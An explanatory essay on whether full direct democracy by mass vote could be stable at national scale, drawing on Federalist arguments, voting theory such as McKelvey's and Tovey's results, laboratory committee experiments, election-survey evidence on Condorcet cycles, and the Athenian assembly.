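# Would direct democracy by mass vote be stable? How to reason about a system never tried at national scale

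## What the question means and why no country has answered it

Direct democracy is a system in which citizens vote on laws and policies themselves. The usual alternative is representative democracy, in which citizens elect a legislature to draft, amend and pass laws on their behalf. Nearly every country has a legislature. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, to which most national parliaments belong, counts 188 of them, with about 44,000 members in total.

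Citizens can vote on laws in an assembly or by mass vote. An assembly is a meeting open to all citizens, who debate and vote in person. In a mass vote, an electorate too large to meet in one place votes by ballot or online. *Direct Democracy* (Beramendi, Ellis and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the intergovernmental institute International IDEA, describes the two main forms of mass vote on laws today. A referendum is a popular vote on a law or amendment that a legislature or government has drafted or passed. An initiative is a proposal that goes to a popular vote because enough citizens signed for it. Signatures can also force a referendum, but in that case lawmakers wrote the text and citizens can only accept or strike it. In Italy, for example, 500,000 voters can demand a referendum on most existing laws, however old.

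In a full direct democracy, a nation of millions would decide all its laws by mass vote, with no elected legislature to draft them, fill the gaps or repair mistakes. No country has ever done this. Referendums and initiatives normally work alongside a parliament. Athens had a citizen assembly with full powers, but Athens was a single city. Switzerland holds frequent national votes but also has a parliament. SGI's *Do citizens have the opportunity to take binding political decisions* estimates that this parliament takes about 95% of federal decisions with no popular vote afterwards. In Schroeder and Lebkowsky's *Does Direct Democracy Scale?*, an online discussion from the early 2000s, David Weisman asked for an example of a country of seven million where everyone could propose and vote on every law and elected representatives had no role, and nobody named one.

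Libya comes closest to having a claim to national direct democracy. Muammar Gaddafi, who ruled from 1969 to 2011, rejected parliaments in his *Green Book* and put every adult into a local congress that met about three times a year. But those congresses chose representatives, and a General People's Congress of about 2,700 of them was formally responsible for national legislation. Because Libya relied on delegates and Gaddafi held the real power throughout, its experience doesn't show what happens when a nation governs itself by mass vote.

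### Why the case is untried

For most of history the obstacle was distance. In October 1787 a New York opponent of the proposed United States constitution, writing as Brutus, argued that a pure democracy could not extend much beyond a city because the people "must all come together to deliberate, and decide" (reprinted by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC) in *Brutus and Publius on the Nature of the Union*, 2025). James Madison, one of the constitution's chief defenders, agreed on this point. He wrote in *The Federalist 14* (1787) that a democracy can extend only as far as its most remote citizens can travel to assemble as often as public business requires. In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill still argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* that the ideal government must be representative, because in any community larger than a small town people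 cannot all take a personal part in more than minor public business.

Postal ballots and the internet have removed the need to travel, and a phone makes it easy to declare an opinion. But Brutus also asked that citizens be able to debate a measure and understand it first, and both remain about as hard as before.

Experimenting with governments is also dangerous. An engineer can try a new engine and go back to the old one if it fails, but Hume, in *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth* (1752), thought that politics allows no such trials. Most people, he thought, obey a government out of respect for its age, and a ruler who replaces it because a theory persuaded him loses that respect. Modern experience gives this worry some support. Beramendi and colleagues know of few cases, if any, in which a country adopted direct votes and later abolished them, since nobody wants to campaign for taking away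 the people's say. A nation that dissolved its parliament might find it just as hard to restore.

There is also very little demand for direct democracy by mass vote. International IDEA's *The case for / against direct democracy* concedes, even in its case in favour, that few would want citizens to make the detailed, everyday decisions that representatives now make.

The history of the United States is a reason to give little weight to the objection that direct democracy has never been tried at national scale. Brutus thought a similar argument against a large republic was strong. He wrote that history had no example of a free republic anywhere near the size of the United States, and that the Greek and Roman republics had turned into tyrannies as they expanded. Madison asked why anyone should reject an experiment merely because it was new. The large republic has lasted more than two centuries,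 so the argument from missing examples failed in the case Brutus applied it to. Its survival is not, however, a reason to expect another untried system to succeed.

### Four senses of stability

People who call a political system unstable may have any of four complaints in mind.

One kind of instability is that decisions keep reversing. Adam Greenfield, who took part in the same discussion as Schroeder and Lebkowsky, imagined American voters deciding whether to belong to a trade agreement and then voting the opposite way the next year, losing a great deal of money and momentum. He rightly added that a reversal might be desirable. Voters who learn something should be free to change course. It is a failure when a decision keeps reversing because of who voted or how someone arranged the options, while opinions stay the same.

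Another is that policies don't fit together. Voters might approve a tax cut and a large rise in school spending on the same day, without anyone being foolish. Suppose a third of voters want low taxes and low spending, a third want high taxes and high spending, and a third want low taxes and high spending, trusting officials to find the money by cutting waste. Both measures pass by two to one, and the treasury has to deliver a combination that only a third of voters wanted. Even if each measure won the same majority every year, the budget would still not add up.

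The third sense of stability is that participation lasts and power does not concentrate in a few hands. A country would fail this test if 70% of adults voted at first but only 10% did after ten years of weekly ballots, while a five-person office chose which proposals went to a vote. Turnout can be low even on grave questions. International IDEA reports turnout of 41%, 33% and 39% for three constitutional referendums in Egypt between 2011 and 2014, and at 33% about one eligible voter in six can carry the result. The five-person office would have agenda control, the power to decide which proposals are voted on, in what wording and in what order. The political scientist Liu, in *Direct democracy isn't feasible in modern societies*, argues that this power grows with numbers, because somebody must set the schedule and pick the speakers, and ordinary members can do less about it as the meeting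 gets bigger. Hume described the same problem, writing that a large body falls into confusion if it debates and otherwise can only accept or refuse what a smaller body puts in front of it.

Last, the constitution has to survive. In a banking panic, voters might approve an emergency law that lets one leader legislate by decree for ten years, and the leader might then cancel all further votes. Madison wrote in *The Federalist 10* that popular assemblies had usually been "as short in their lives, as they have been violent in their deaths".

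Sometimes a system passes one of these tests because it fails another. For example, an office that never let a question back onto the ballot would ensure that every vote settled the question, by taking away everyone else's power to reconsider it.

### Models and experience

Beliefs about a system that nobody has used come from two sources. One is a model of behaviour, which is a set of assumptions about how people choose, from which outcomes follow. For example, if we assume that every shopper in a supermarket that hasn't opened yet will join the shortest queue, we can predict that the queues will be about the same length. The other source is tested experience, which is knowledge of what happened when people used an existing system. A regular at the old supermarket has learned from queuing there that the till by the door is the slowest on Saturdays, but that may not hold in the new building.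 The model can be applied to the new building from the first morning, but its prediction will be wrong if shoppers choose their till for some other reason, such as not wanting to carry a basket across the shop.

Two British writers had this quarrel about government itself. In an 1820 essay, James Mill ruled out direct democracy by deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill* sets out his steps. Mill argued that people seek pleasure and avoid pain, and because work is painful, they will live off the work of others if they can. Government exists to stop them. A king or an aristocracy would exploit people in the same way, and direct democracy would take up time that everyone needs for productive work. He concluded that only representative government could work, provided that frequent elections and short terms tie the representatives' interests to those of the voters.

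To see how much time voting on every law could take, suppose a country passes 200 laws a year and a conscientious citizen needs an hour to read each one. Every adult would spend 200 hours a year, or five working weeks, on reading laws. For ten million adults, that is two billion hours a year. A parliament of 500 members could read the same laws in a total of 100,000 hours.

The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay attacked James Mill's essay "Government" in 1829, arguing that experience teaches more about politics than theory does. He said the supposed law of self-interest was empty if it meant only that people do what they choose to do, and false if it meant that they always put themselves first. Scholars still argue over how fair it is to portray Mill as reasoning purely by deduction, and *Induction, Deduction, and James Mill's "Government"* (2015) disputes that portrayal. Macaulay's advice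 to rely on experience is of little help with full direct democracy, however, because there is no record of it, so we have to use some model.

Models of the same untried system can support opposite conclusions, and Madison's does so on its own. In *The Federalist 10*, Madison gave two reasons why a republic controls factions (groups who share an interest hostile to the rights of others) better than a democracy does. Elected representatives filter the public's views. And a large country contains so many different interests that a majority will seldom share a motive to oppress anyone, or manage to act together if it does. Full direct democracy would have the size without the representatives. Madison never considered that combination, because he defined a pure democracy as "a small number of citizens" who assemble in person. His first reason implies that it would control factions worse than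 a republic, and his second implies that it would control them better than a small democracy. The second reason has probably weakened since 1787, because it relied partly on how hard it was for scattered people to discover that they agreed.

### Why partial trials count, and what to ask of them

Experience can still test the parts of a model. James Mill's argument assumes that voting on everything takes more time than people will give, and any place that votes often can show whether citizens stop voting, even if it also has a parliament. How much a trial proves depends on whether its conditions were easier or harder than those of the full system. If voters pass budgets that don't add up even when a legislature can fix them, removing the legislature is unlikely to help. Budgets that do add up are weaker evidence for direct democracy than they seem, since the legislature may have fixed them.

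Four questions apply to every case: how many people voted, how much they decided, whether there was also an elected body, and how long the system lasted.

The size of an electorate matters only if something gets worse as it grows. Alex Schroeder, defending direct democracy, asked critics to name that something. He argued that if a harmful effect grows faster than the population, the system must stop working at some size, and he asked what that size is and what the signs are. It's a fair demand. Jon Lebkowsky, replying to an earlier post by Schroeder, had said that size was only part of the matter, because people from different backgrounds can read the same proposal differently. A large, uniform electorate may therefore be an easier case than a smaller, mixed one.

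It is easy to overestimate how much voters decided by counting the ballots they cast. Beramendi and colleagues report that Uruguay keeps fiscal policy out of popular votes, and that Italy excludes tax and budget laws, amnesties and treaties. Under such rules, citizens can vote for decades without ever having to make revenue match spending.

An elected body changes outcomes even when it represents opinion accurately. Beramendi and colleagues show this with an example inspired by the Finnish political scientist Hannu Nurmi. Party A has two-thirds of the voters and two-thirds of the seats, and party B has the rest. A's supporters oppose a reform by 60% to 40%, while B's supporters all want it. In parliament, members follow their party's line and the reform loses by 67 to 33. In a referendum, the 40% of A's supporters who favour it (about 27% of all voters) join B's 33%, and it passes with 60%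 even though nobody has changed their mind. Removing a parliament therefore changes which laws pass, as well as who drafts and repairs them.

How long a trial lasts matters most for the third and fourth senses of stability. Turnout at a first vote may be high because the vote is new, and a constitution that survives five calm years has not yet been tested by a war or a financial collapse. How a trial ended also matters. Liu lists foreign conquest, civil strife and tyranny among the fates of past direct democracies, but a city that fell to a stronger army may have been governing itself well until then.

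## A theorem that predicted endless instability, and the tests of it

Mathematicians have worried about whether votes settle since 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that a majority can contradict itself. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal have to decide what to do with a budget surplus, and that they rank the options like this:

- Ann: tax cut, then hospitals, then paying off debt
- Ben: hospitals, then paying off debt, then tax cut
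- Cal: paying off debt, then tax cut, then hospitals

Ann and Cal prefer the tax cut to hospitals. Ann and Ben prefer hospitals to paying off debt. But Ben and Cal prefer paying off debt to the tax cut. This is a majority cycle, in which two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to whichever option wins. It occurs even though each voter ranks the options consistently.

In the simplest form of agenda control, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the first vote is between the tax cut and hospitals, the tax cut wins but then loses to paying off debt. If the first vote is between paying off debt and the tax cut, hospitals win in the end. If it is between hospitals and paying off debt, the tax cut wins in the end.

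Many sets of rankings produce no cycle, but dividing money always produces one if people care only about their own share. Suppose the three have 100 dollars to divide and start with a split of 34, 33 and 33. Ann and Ben can vote for 50 each and nothing for Cal. Cal can then offer Ann 60 and keep 40, and Ben, who now has nothing, can offer Cal an even split that leaves Ann out. Any division can be outvoted, because somebody always has some money and the other two can vote to take it and share it. Crès and Tvede (2025) point out in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* that the same is true of any larger group dividing a cake, where everyone except one person can always gain from a new division. A full direct democracy would face this problem in every budget.

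### McKelvey's theorem

Most work on the subject uses the spatial model, which treats policies as points on a map. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is nearer to it. With a single issue, the map is a line and voting settles on one policy. If five voters want tax rates of 10%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 50%, then 25% beats every other rate, because three voters oppose any cut from it and three oppose any rise.

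With two issues, this usually fails. Suppose Ann wants to spend 10 billion on schools and 10 billion on roads, Ben wants 20 on schools and 10 on roads, and Cal wants 10 on schools and 20 on roads. They start from a compromise of 13 billion on each, then hold four votes.

| Budget (schools, roads) | Who votes for it | Distance from Ann's ideal | From Ben's | From Cal's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13 | (starting point) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
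| 15, 15 | Ben and Cal | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 6, 15 | Ann and Cal | 6.4 | 14.9 | 6.4 |
| 6, 6 | Ann and Ben | 5.7 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 23, 23 | Ben and Cal | 18.4 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

A majority gained at every step, yet all three voters like the final budget less than the one they started with.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that with two or more issues there is almost never an unbeatable policy, one that no majority would replace. Where there is none, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, however extreme. The 1976 proof assumed that voters prefer whichever policy is nearer to their ideal. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences.

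The exceptions are fragile. When an odd number of voters all want different things, a policy is unbeatable only if it is one voter's ideal and the others pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. A slight change in what one voter wants can destroy this balance.

McKelvey also concluded that someone who controlled the agenda could lead the voters to any outcome they liked. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list the assumptions behind this conclusion. The agenda setter has to know what every voter wants, and voters have to support proposals that are only slightly better for them. The setter also has to reveal the proposals one at a time, so that nobody can see where they lead, and there must be no limit on the number of proposals or how much they differ.

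### Riker's conclusion

In 1982 the American political scientist William Riker argued from these results that if the outcome depends on the order of voting, it is arbitrary, and it makes no sense to call it what the people want. He expected wide swings in policy, especially in a bitterly divided society, because people who lose badly have more reason to overturn the result. Riker claimed to find cycles throughout history, including in the events that led to the American Civil War. Gerry Mackie re-examined these cases in 2003 and argued that every one relied on false assumptions about what the people involved had wanted.

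Even if Riker had been right about the history, the theorem doesn't predict chaos. It proves that a chain of votes exists, but not that anyone would follow it to the end, because it doesn't specify who would propose each step or why they would keep going.

### Rules that limit the agenda

The economist Gordon Tullock asked in the title of a 1981 article, "Why so much stability?" Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast answered that legislatures are stable because their rules limit which proposals can compete, whereas the theorem assumes that any proposal can be put to a vote against any other.

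Suppose each vote can change only one number in the budget. Ann and Cal both want 10 billion for schools, so 10 wins. Ann and Ben both want 10 billion for roads, so 10 wins there too. No further vote on a single issue can change the result. Ben and Cal would both prefer 15 billion for each, but the rule keeps the budget stable by preventing them from making that deal. A nation that voted on one question at a time would get some of this protection, but it would be less stable in the second sense, because nobody would weigh schools against roads.

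Another common rule is that the existing law must be one of the options in the final vote. Feld and colleagues note that this is normal in British and American parliamentary procedure, and that it stops an agenda setter from getting anything that a majority likes less than the existing law. A referendum on a single proposal works the same way. But the protection covers only one ballot. Once a proposal passes, it becomes the existing law, and next year's proposal only has to beat that. Ten years of ballots would look much more like McKelvey's chain, and whoever chose the proposals could have far more power than they seemed to have in any single vote.

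Riker had a good reply to Shepsle and Weingast: people choose the rules too. Voters who keep losing under a rule will try to change it, so the instability may only move from policies to rules. This is a bigger worry for full direct democracy than for a parliament, unless the constitution prevents an ordinary majority from changing the voting rules.

A more drastic remedy is to require more than a simple majority to change anything. Crès and Tvede recount Joseph Greenberg's 1979 result that, with *d* issues, an unbeatable policy is certain to exist only if replacing the existing policy takes a majority larger than *d*/(*d* + 1). That means more than half for one issue, more than two-thirds for two and more than 90% for nine. A national budget has hundreds of items, so this rule would require near-unanimity. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff later showed that 64% is enough for any number of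 issues if opinion thins out steadily away from a middle ground. Under that rule, 36% of voters could still keep a law that everyone else wanted to repeal.

### What changes as the electorate grows

McKelvey's theorem applies to three voters and to thirty million, so at first the number of voters seems not to matter. If voters' ideal points fall at random, the chance of an unbeatable policy is zero with three or more issues, and also with two issues and an odd number of voters. Craig Tovey of Georgia Tech later solved the remaining case, two issues and an even number of voters.

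Tovey (2010), in *The Probability of Majority Rule Instability in the 2D Euclidean Model*, started from the fact that an unbeatable policy would almost certainly have to be some voter's ideal point. If a line through that point is turned through half a circle, its two ends must pass the other voters in strict alternation. Otherwise, a majority would lie on one side of the line and would vote to move the policy that way. With 12 voters, this alternation is about as likely as throwing six balls at random into six boxes and getting one in each. The chance that any voter's ideal point passes the test is a few per cent at most, and below 1% with 22 voters.

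A nation would therefore have almost no chance of finding a strictly unbeatable policy. But the only proposals that can beat a policy may be so close to it that nobody would bother to campaign for them. How far majority votes can move policy matters more, and that can depend greatly on the size of the electorate.

The usual measure of this is the yolk. A median line is any line across the policy map with no more than half the voters on either side of it. If all the median lines cross at one point, that point is unbeatable. Usually they don't, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches them all. Feld and colleagues proved that a single majority vote can move policy away from the centre of the yolk by at most twice the yolk's radius. Two votes are enough to reach any policy closer to the centre than the present one.

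For Ann, Ben and Cal, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle formed by their ideal budgets. Its radius is about 2.9 billion, so each vote can move the budget up to 5.9 billion further out. If the radius were 0.1 billion, it would take at least 70 votes to move the budget from 13 and 13 to 23 and 23, and the proposals would have to swing back and forth across the map.

Tovey (1990), in *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, proved that the yolk shrinks towards a point as the number of voters grows, provided that opinion has a centre. A centre here is a point such that any line that misses it has less than half of opinion on its far side. An even spread across a square and a bell-shaped spread around a middle both meet this condition. If 600 voters are drawn at random from an even spread across a square, the chance that the yolk's radius exceeds a fifth of the square's side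 is less than 1 in 15,000.

Having more voters doesn't make a country more stable if they split into three camps. If a third of the voters sit at each corner of a triangle, the yolk stays about the size of the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, no matter how many voters there are. The voters in the earlier tax and spending example split this way, so that electorate would be no more stable if it were a million times larger.

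Even a tiny yolk doesn't guarantee that an unbeatable policy exists. *The Instability of Instability* (Tovey, 1991) assumes that voters support a proposal only if it is better than the existing policy by some minimum amount, perhaps because changing the law costs money or because nobody is sure how the new law will work. Under this assumption, if opinion has a centre, the chance that an unbeatable policy exists approaches 100% as the electorate grows, however small the minimum is.

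Among five voters, three may well lean the same way by chance, and they can outvote the other two to move policy away from the exact centre of opinion. Among five million, the numbers on each side of the centre will be very close to equal. A few voters near the dividing line would gain almost nothing from a change, and without their support every rival proposal falls short of half.

Other small changes to the model have the same effect. These include ruling out proposals almost identical to the existing policy, allowing only round numbers (Tovey remarks that nobody proposes a tax rate of 21.4627%), and assuming that a fixed share of voters always supports the existing policy. Tullock had argued informally in 1967 that near the centre people would see new proposals as trivial changes and vote to adjourn. Tovey's proof made that argument rigorous.

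The weak point is the assumption that opinion has a perfect centre. Tovey doubted that any real population has one, although data on the United States Senate in 1985, with two large opposing groups and a smaller one between them, looked roughly consistent with it. If opinion is lopsided, voters have to be more reluctant to change policy. Demanding a minimum improvement larger than the radius of the yolk is enough for stability, which for Ann, Ben and Cal would mean a gain of more than 2.9 billion. So a large electorate is likely to be stable if its opinions are nearly balanced or its voters are quite attached to existing policy, but one with lopsided opinions and voters eager for change could be unstable at any size.

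In the standard model, voters support any small change that brings policy even slightly nearer to their ideal, including one that goes mostly sideways. Crès and Tvede considered more reluctant voters, who accept only changes within 45 degrees of some favoured direction and otherwise stick with the existing policy. They found that an unbeatable policy then always exists, however many issues there are and however opinion is spread, even if it has no centre.

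A large electorate also helps stability when voters choose from a short list. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, observed that a voter who ranks three options A, B, C cancels out one who ranks them C, B, A. Suppose 990,000 voters rank the options at random. Opposite rankings will nearly cancel, typically leaving a surplus of several hundred voters one way or the other. If another 10,000 voters, 1% of the total, all see the options as running left to right and rank them accordingly, their preferences will usually decide the result, and there will be no cycle. News coverage that describes every choice in left-right terms could be enough to produce such a group.

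### Committees in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the theorem directly by giving people a financial reason to prefer particular policies. *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey 2005) describes the classic test, which Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott ran in 1978. Each of 65 five-person committees had to choose a point on a blackboard. The closer the choice was to a member's assigned ideal point, the more that member earned. Discussion began at a point that paid everyone badly. Anyone could propose a different point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it, and the meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

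In some committees, Fiorina and Plott assigned the members' points so that one policy was unbeatable. In others, they moved one member's point a short distance so that no policy was unbeatable. If the theorem described behaviour, that small shift would have let the committees end up anywhere, but the choices clustered in the same central area in both cases. Plott later got similar results with committees of 23 to 45 members.

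Agenda control did matter. When one member could block proposals, the outcomes spread out along the line between the unbeatable point and that member's ideal. Fairness mattered too. Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller designed a three-person committee in which the unbeatable option was different from the fair one, which gave everybody something. The fair option won eight times out of ten.

If a committee adjourns after one decision, we can't tell whether it would have reversed that decision later. An experiment at the University of Cologne in the winter of 2012–13 therefore had each committee make 20 decisions in a row. The 240 participants, nearly all students, formed 48 committees of five, which chose policies on a map of 200 by 150 units. In every round a computer picked one member at random, who could keep the current policy or propose another for a vote. Members couldn't talk to each other,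 but they could see what each option would pay everyone. The experiment varied whether an unbeatable policy existed and how far apart the members' interests were. The figures below are the average distance policy moved per round.

| | Unbeatable policy exists | No unbeatable policy |
|---|---|---|
| Interests close together | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Interests far apart | 24.9 | 27.5 |

Pushing the members' interests apart made policy move about three or four times as far. Riker was therefore right that conflict brings larger swings, but cycles can't be the main reason, because the swings were almost as large when there was an unbeatable policy as when there wasn't.

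The committees didn't seem very attracted to the unbeatable policy either. They chose it in 15% of decisions when members' interests were close and 23% when they were far apart. Of the 15 committees that reached it, 12 later moved away. Fairness is the most likely explanation, since in a quarter of all decisions the proposer suggested a policy that paid them less than the current one.

These results count against predicting stability from the geometry of opinion alone. But they come from groups of five who could freely change policy every few minutes. A national ballot takes months of campaigning, which gives people a reason to keep existing policy. Five people may also find it easier to be fair to each other than five million would.

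### Cycles in real elections

If cycles were common, they should appear in surveys that ask people to rate several parties or candidates. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) examined 253 national elections in 59 countries, using ratings from more than 424,000 people. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared every pair of parties or candidates. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented an overall winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, Peru's in 2011, but that cycle disappeared when they corrected for groups of voters the survey had under-represented. Of 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates, only five formed a cycle.

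Cycles are also rare in samples from election surveys in Germany, France and the United States, according to *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that in American elections where voters ranked the candidates, the winner was almost always someone who would have beaten every rival in a two-way race. Barbaro and Kurella mention two national elections in which earlier researchers had found a probable cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the United States' in 2016.

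An option that beats all the others is less common outside politics. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a mixed collection of rankings, including Formula 1 seasons, the Tour de France and comparisons of cities. One option beat all the others in 86% of these, but only 37% of the city rankings had such a winner. Cities can be good or bad in many unrelated ways, whereas parties mostly compete along a few lines of conflict. Barbaro and Kurella found that people's ratings of a party fell steadily with its distance from them on the left-right scale, and they think this is why cycles are so rare.

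That explanation limits what we can infer from the surveys about full direct democracy. A party bundles hundreds of policies into one package with a place on the left-right scale. Without parties in a legislature, people would vote on the policies themselves, and deciding how to divide money between regions may be more like dividing the 100 dollars than choosing between left and right. Ordinary referendums provide little evidence about this, because a vote between two options can't produce a cycle.

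There is some evidence about dividing money, but it comes from a legislature. Thomas Stratmann studied federal grants to American congressional districts from 1985 to 1990. If majorities had been cycling, districts that did well in one year should have done badly in another, and the totals should have evened out. Instead, the same districts tended to keep winning. This may be because Congress has the kind of rules that Shepsle and Weingast described. The pattern also illustrates how a stable majority can be bad for the people outside it.

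### When voters agree on the goal

The theorems so far are about people who want different things. Condorcet also studied people who want the same thing but don't know how to get it, such as voters who all want fewer road deaths and have to guess which of two laws would save more lives. His jury theorem holds that if each voter is more likely than not to be right and voters make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

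If voters make mistakes independently, the majority in a large electorate is almost always right when each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and almost always wrong when each is slightly less likely. In the last row of this table, mistakes are not independent because everyone follows the same news. On 60% of questions the news is helpful and each voter has a 55% chance of being right. On the other 40% it is misleading and the chance is 45%. Voters are still right 51% of the time on average.

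| Accuracy of each voter | Chance that a majority of 101 is right | Chance that a majority of 10,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 98% |
| 49% | 42% | 2% |
| 51% on average, with shared news | 57% | 60% |

With shared news, ten million voters would do no better than 10,001. They would be right only when the news was helpful, which would be on 60% of questions.

This matters for stability as well as accuracy. Suppose two separate groups of 101 voters answer the same question, and each voter is 51% accurate and makes mistakes independently. The groups would agree only about 51% of the time, so a second vote would be almost as likely to reverse the first as to confirm it. Two groups of 10,001 would agree about 96% of the time. They would agree just as often if each voter were 49% accurate, but usually on the wrong answer, so a large electorate's decision can be stable without being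 correct.

A large electorate can also behave like a small one. Heese and Lauermann (2024), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem without Symmetry*, give an example in which three voters follow their own information, while half of the rest always vote for one option and half for the other. The fixed votes cancel out, so the three decide the result. If each of them is right 60% of the time, the electorate is right about 65% of the time, even if it has millions of members. No one has a reason to vote differently, given how everyone else is voting. Heese and Lauermann prove that failures of this kind disappear in large electorates if every voter has at least a small chance of being a committed supporter of either side. Their proof still requires voters' information to be independent.

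## Athens: a citizen assembly with full powers

The committees in the laboratory had five members each. In Athens, thousands of citizens met about forty times a year to decide laws, taxes and wars, with no elected legislature, for most of the period from 508 to 322 BC. The historian Hansen (1976), in *How Many Athenians Attended the Ecclesia?*, calls it the only important example of direct democracy that we know anything about. (The ecclesia was the assembly.)

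### How the system worked

Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not vote, and from the middle of the fifth century BC a man needed two citizen parents to qualify. According to the *Athenian Constitution*, attributed to Aristotle, the men of his district voted when he was eighteen on whether he was old enough and of citizen birth. If they decided that he wasn't free-born and he lost his appeal, the state sold him into slavery. Carugati and Ober (2023), in *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413-403 BCE)*, put the number of citizens at up to 50,000 out of about 350,000 residents in the mid-fifth century BC, and about 30,000 out of 250,000 in the later fourth, so roughly one resident in eight could vote.

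Any citizen could speak in the assembly and make proposals, and after the speeches the citizens voted by show of hands. But they could vote only on matters that a Council of Five Hundred had already considered and put on the agenda. Sometimes the Council recommended a policy, and sometimes it just opened the question for debate.

The Council controlled the Assembly's agenda, which could have made it the real government. The Athenians reduced that risk by choosing its members by lot, fifty from each of ten tribes, for one year at a time. Nobody could serve more than twice in his life. Each tribe's fifty members ran daily business for about a tenth of the year, and every day they drew lots for a president, who kept the state seal and the keys to the treasuries. Nobody could be president twice. The official year had about 354 days, so if the Athenians kept to this rule, more than 10,000 different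 men held the post over any thirty years.

The Athenians also chose most officials by lot, although they elected their generals and a few financial officers. Each year 6,000 men swore an oath as jurors, and a panel of them, usually 201 to 501 men, heard each case. The jurors listened to both sides and voted by secret ballot without discussing the case, and their decision was final.

Most citizens missed any given meeting of the assembly. Hansen estimated the largest possible attendance from the size of the meeting place, a hillside called the Pnyx. At 0.4 square metres per person, it held about 6,000 people in the fifth century BC. There were some 43,000 citizens then, so no more than one in seven could attend. After a rebuilding around 400 BC, it held between 6,500 and 8,000.

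Hansen argued that normal turnout at the assembly in the fourth century BC was at least 6,000, not the 2,000 or 3,000 that earlier historians thought. A grant of citizenship needed a second vote at the next meeting, with at least 6,000 people casting ballots, and Athens probably made more than a hundred such grants between 368 and 322 BC. The Athenians would hardly have kept this rule if they couldn't count on 6,000 people turning up. That was about a fifth of the citizens if there were 30,000, or more than a quarter if there were 21,000, as Hansen assumed.

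Athens had to work to get this turnout. In the fifth century BC, according to an ancient commentator on the comic playwright Aristophanes, officials swept people out of the marketplace with a rope covered in red dye and fined anyone it marked. After 403 BC the Athenians at first refused to pay people for attending, and Aristotle reports that people didn't come. The city then introduced a payment of one obol, which soon rose to three. Later in the fourth century BC, according to Aristotle, an ordinary meeting paid six obols and a principal one nine, while a day on a jury paid three. Hansen put the cost at about 50 talents a year, one of the largest items in the budget. Participation lasted for generations and probably rose, but the state had to pay for it.

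### Madison's case against pure democracy

Madison argued in *The Federalist 10* that factions are unavoidable because people will always differ in their property and opinions. The majority can vote down a minority faction, so the danger is a majority faction. Madison relied on the variety of interests in a large country to prevent one. A small society lacks that variety, and an assembly makes it easy for a majority to act together, which leaves the minority unprotected. For example, a majority that sets the taxes saves every shilling it shifts onto the minority.

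*The Federalist 55*, which historians usually credit to Madison too, makes a separate argument about crowds. Publius, the pen name on all these essays, thought sixty or seventy men could be trusted with more power than six or seven, but that six or seven thousand would be worse, because passion takes over in any very large meeting. He wrote that "every Athenian assembly would still have been a mob" even if every citizen had been a Socrates.

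The argument about crowds hardly applies to a nation whose citizens vote at home. But in *The Federalist 63* (1788), Madison warned that a scattered people, though less prone to violent passions, might stay misled for longer once "interested men" had deceived them. In that essay he also accused the Athenians of voting the same citizens "the hemlock on one day, and statues on the next".

### What the assembly did in wartime

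Most of the evidence for this charge comes from the Peloponnesian War, which Athens fought against Sparta from 431 to 404 BC. In 427 BC Athens put down a revolt by its ally Mytilene. The assembly voted to kill all the city's men and enslave the women and children, and sent a warship with the order. By the next day many citizens thought this too harsh, so the assembly met again, changed its decision and sent a second ship. According to Thucydides, an Athenian general who wrote a history of the war, the second ship arrived just in time to prevent the massacre.

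The assembly changed its mind on one question and then kept to its new decision, so this wasn't a majority cycle of the kind McKelvey's theorem covers. The fault was that Athens could act on a vote before citizens had time to reconsider it, and a compulsory delay would have fixed that.

In 415 BC the assembly voted enthusiastically to send a huge expedition to Sicily, hoping to restore the city's strength with plunder and conscripts. Carugati and Ober note that the debate broke the rule against voting on anything not on the published agenda, and that supporters justified this by appealing to the will of the majority. By 413 BC Athens had lost most of its navy and perhaps 10,000 men. The broken rule is stronger evidence against direct democracy than the defeat, because it shows that a majority in a hurry could ignore the procedure meant to slow it down. The defeat itself is weak evidence,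 since parliaments and kings have started disastrous wars too.

Something similar happened in 406 BC. Athens won a naval battle near the Arginusae islands, but its generals failed to rescue the survivors from damaged Athenian ships. The assembly condemned the generals together, without the trials that the law required, and this time the Athenians couldn't reverse their decision. Aristotle says that some of the generals hadn't fought in the battle and that others had themselves needed rescuing. One citizen tried to stop the vote by prosecuting the proposal as unlawful, but gave up when people threatened him. This episode best fits Madison's description of a mob.

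Carugati and Ober trace these failures to a fault in the constitution. No other body could overrule the assembly, nobody kept systematic records of its decisions, and no rule required new decisions to be consistent with existing law. Athens therefore did badly on the second kind of stability, consistency between policies. It also couldn't make believable promises, because a simple majority could ignore any earlier decision. After the defeat in Sicily, this frightened rich citizens, who had paid for most of the war and didn't know how much more the assembly would take from them.

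### Two coups and a conquest

| Years BC | Who governed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 508–411 | The assembly, with few limits | It voted power away during a campaign of murder |
| 411–410 | The Four Hundred, then the Five Thousand | The Athenians removed both |
| 410–404 | The assembly | Sparta won the war |
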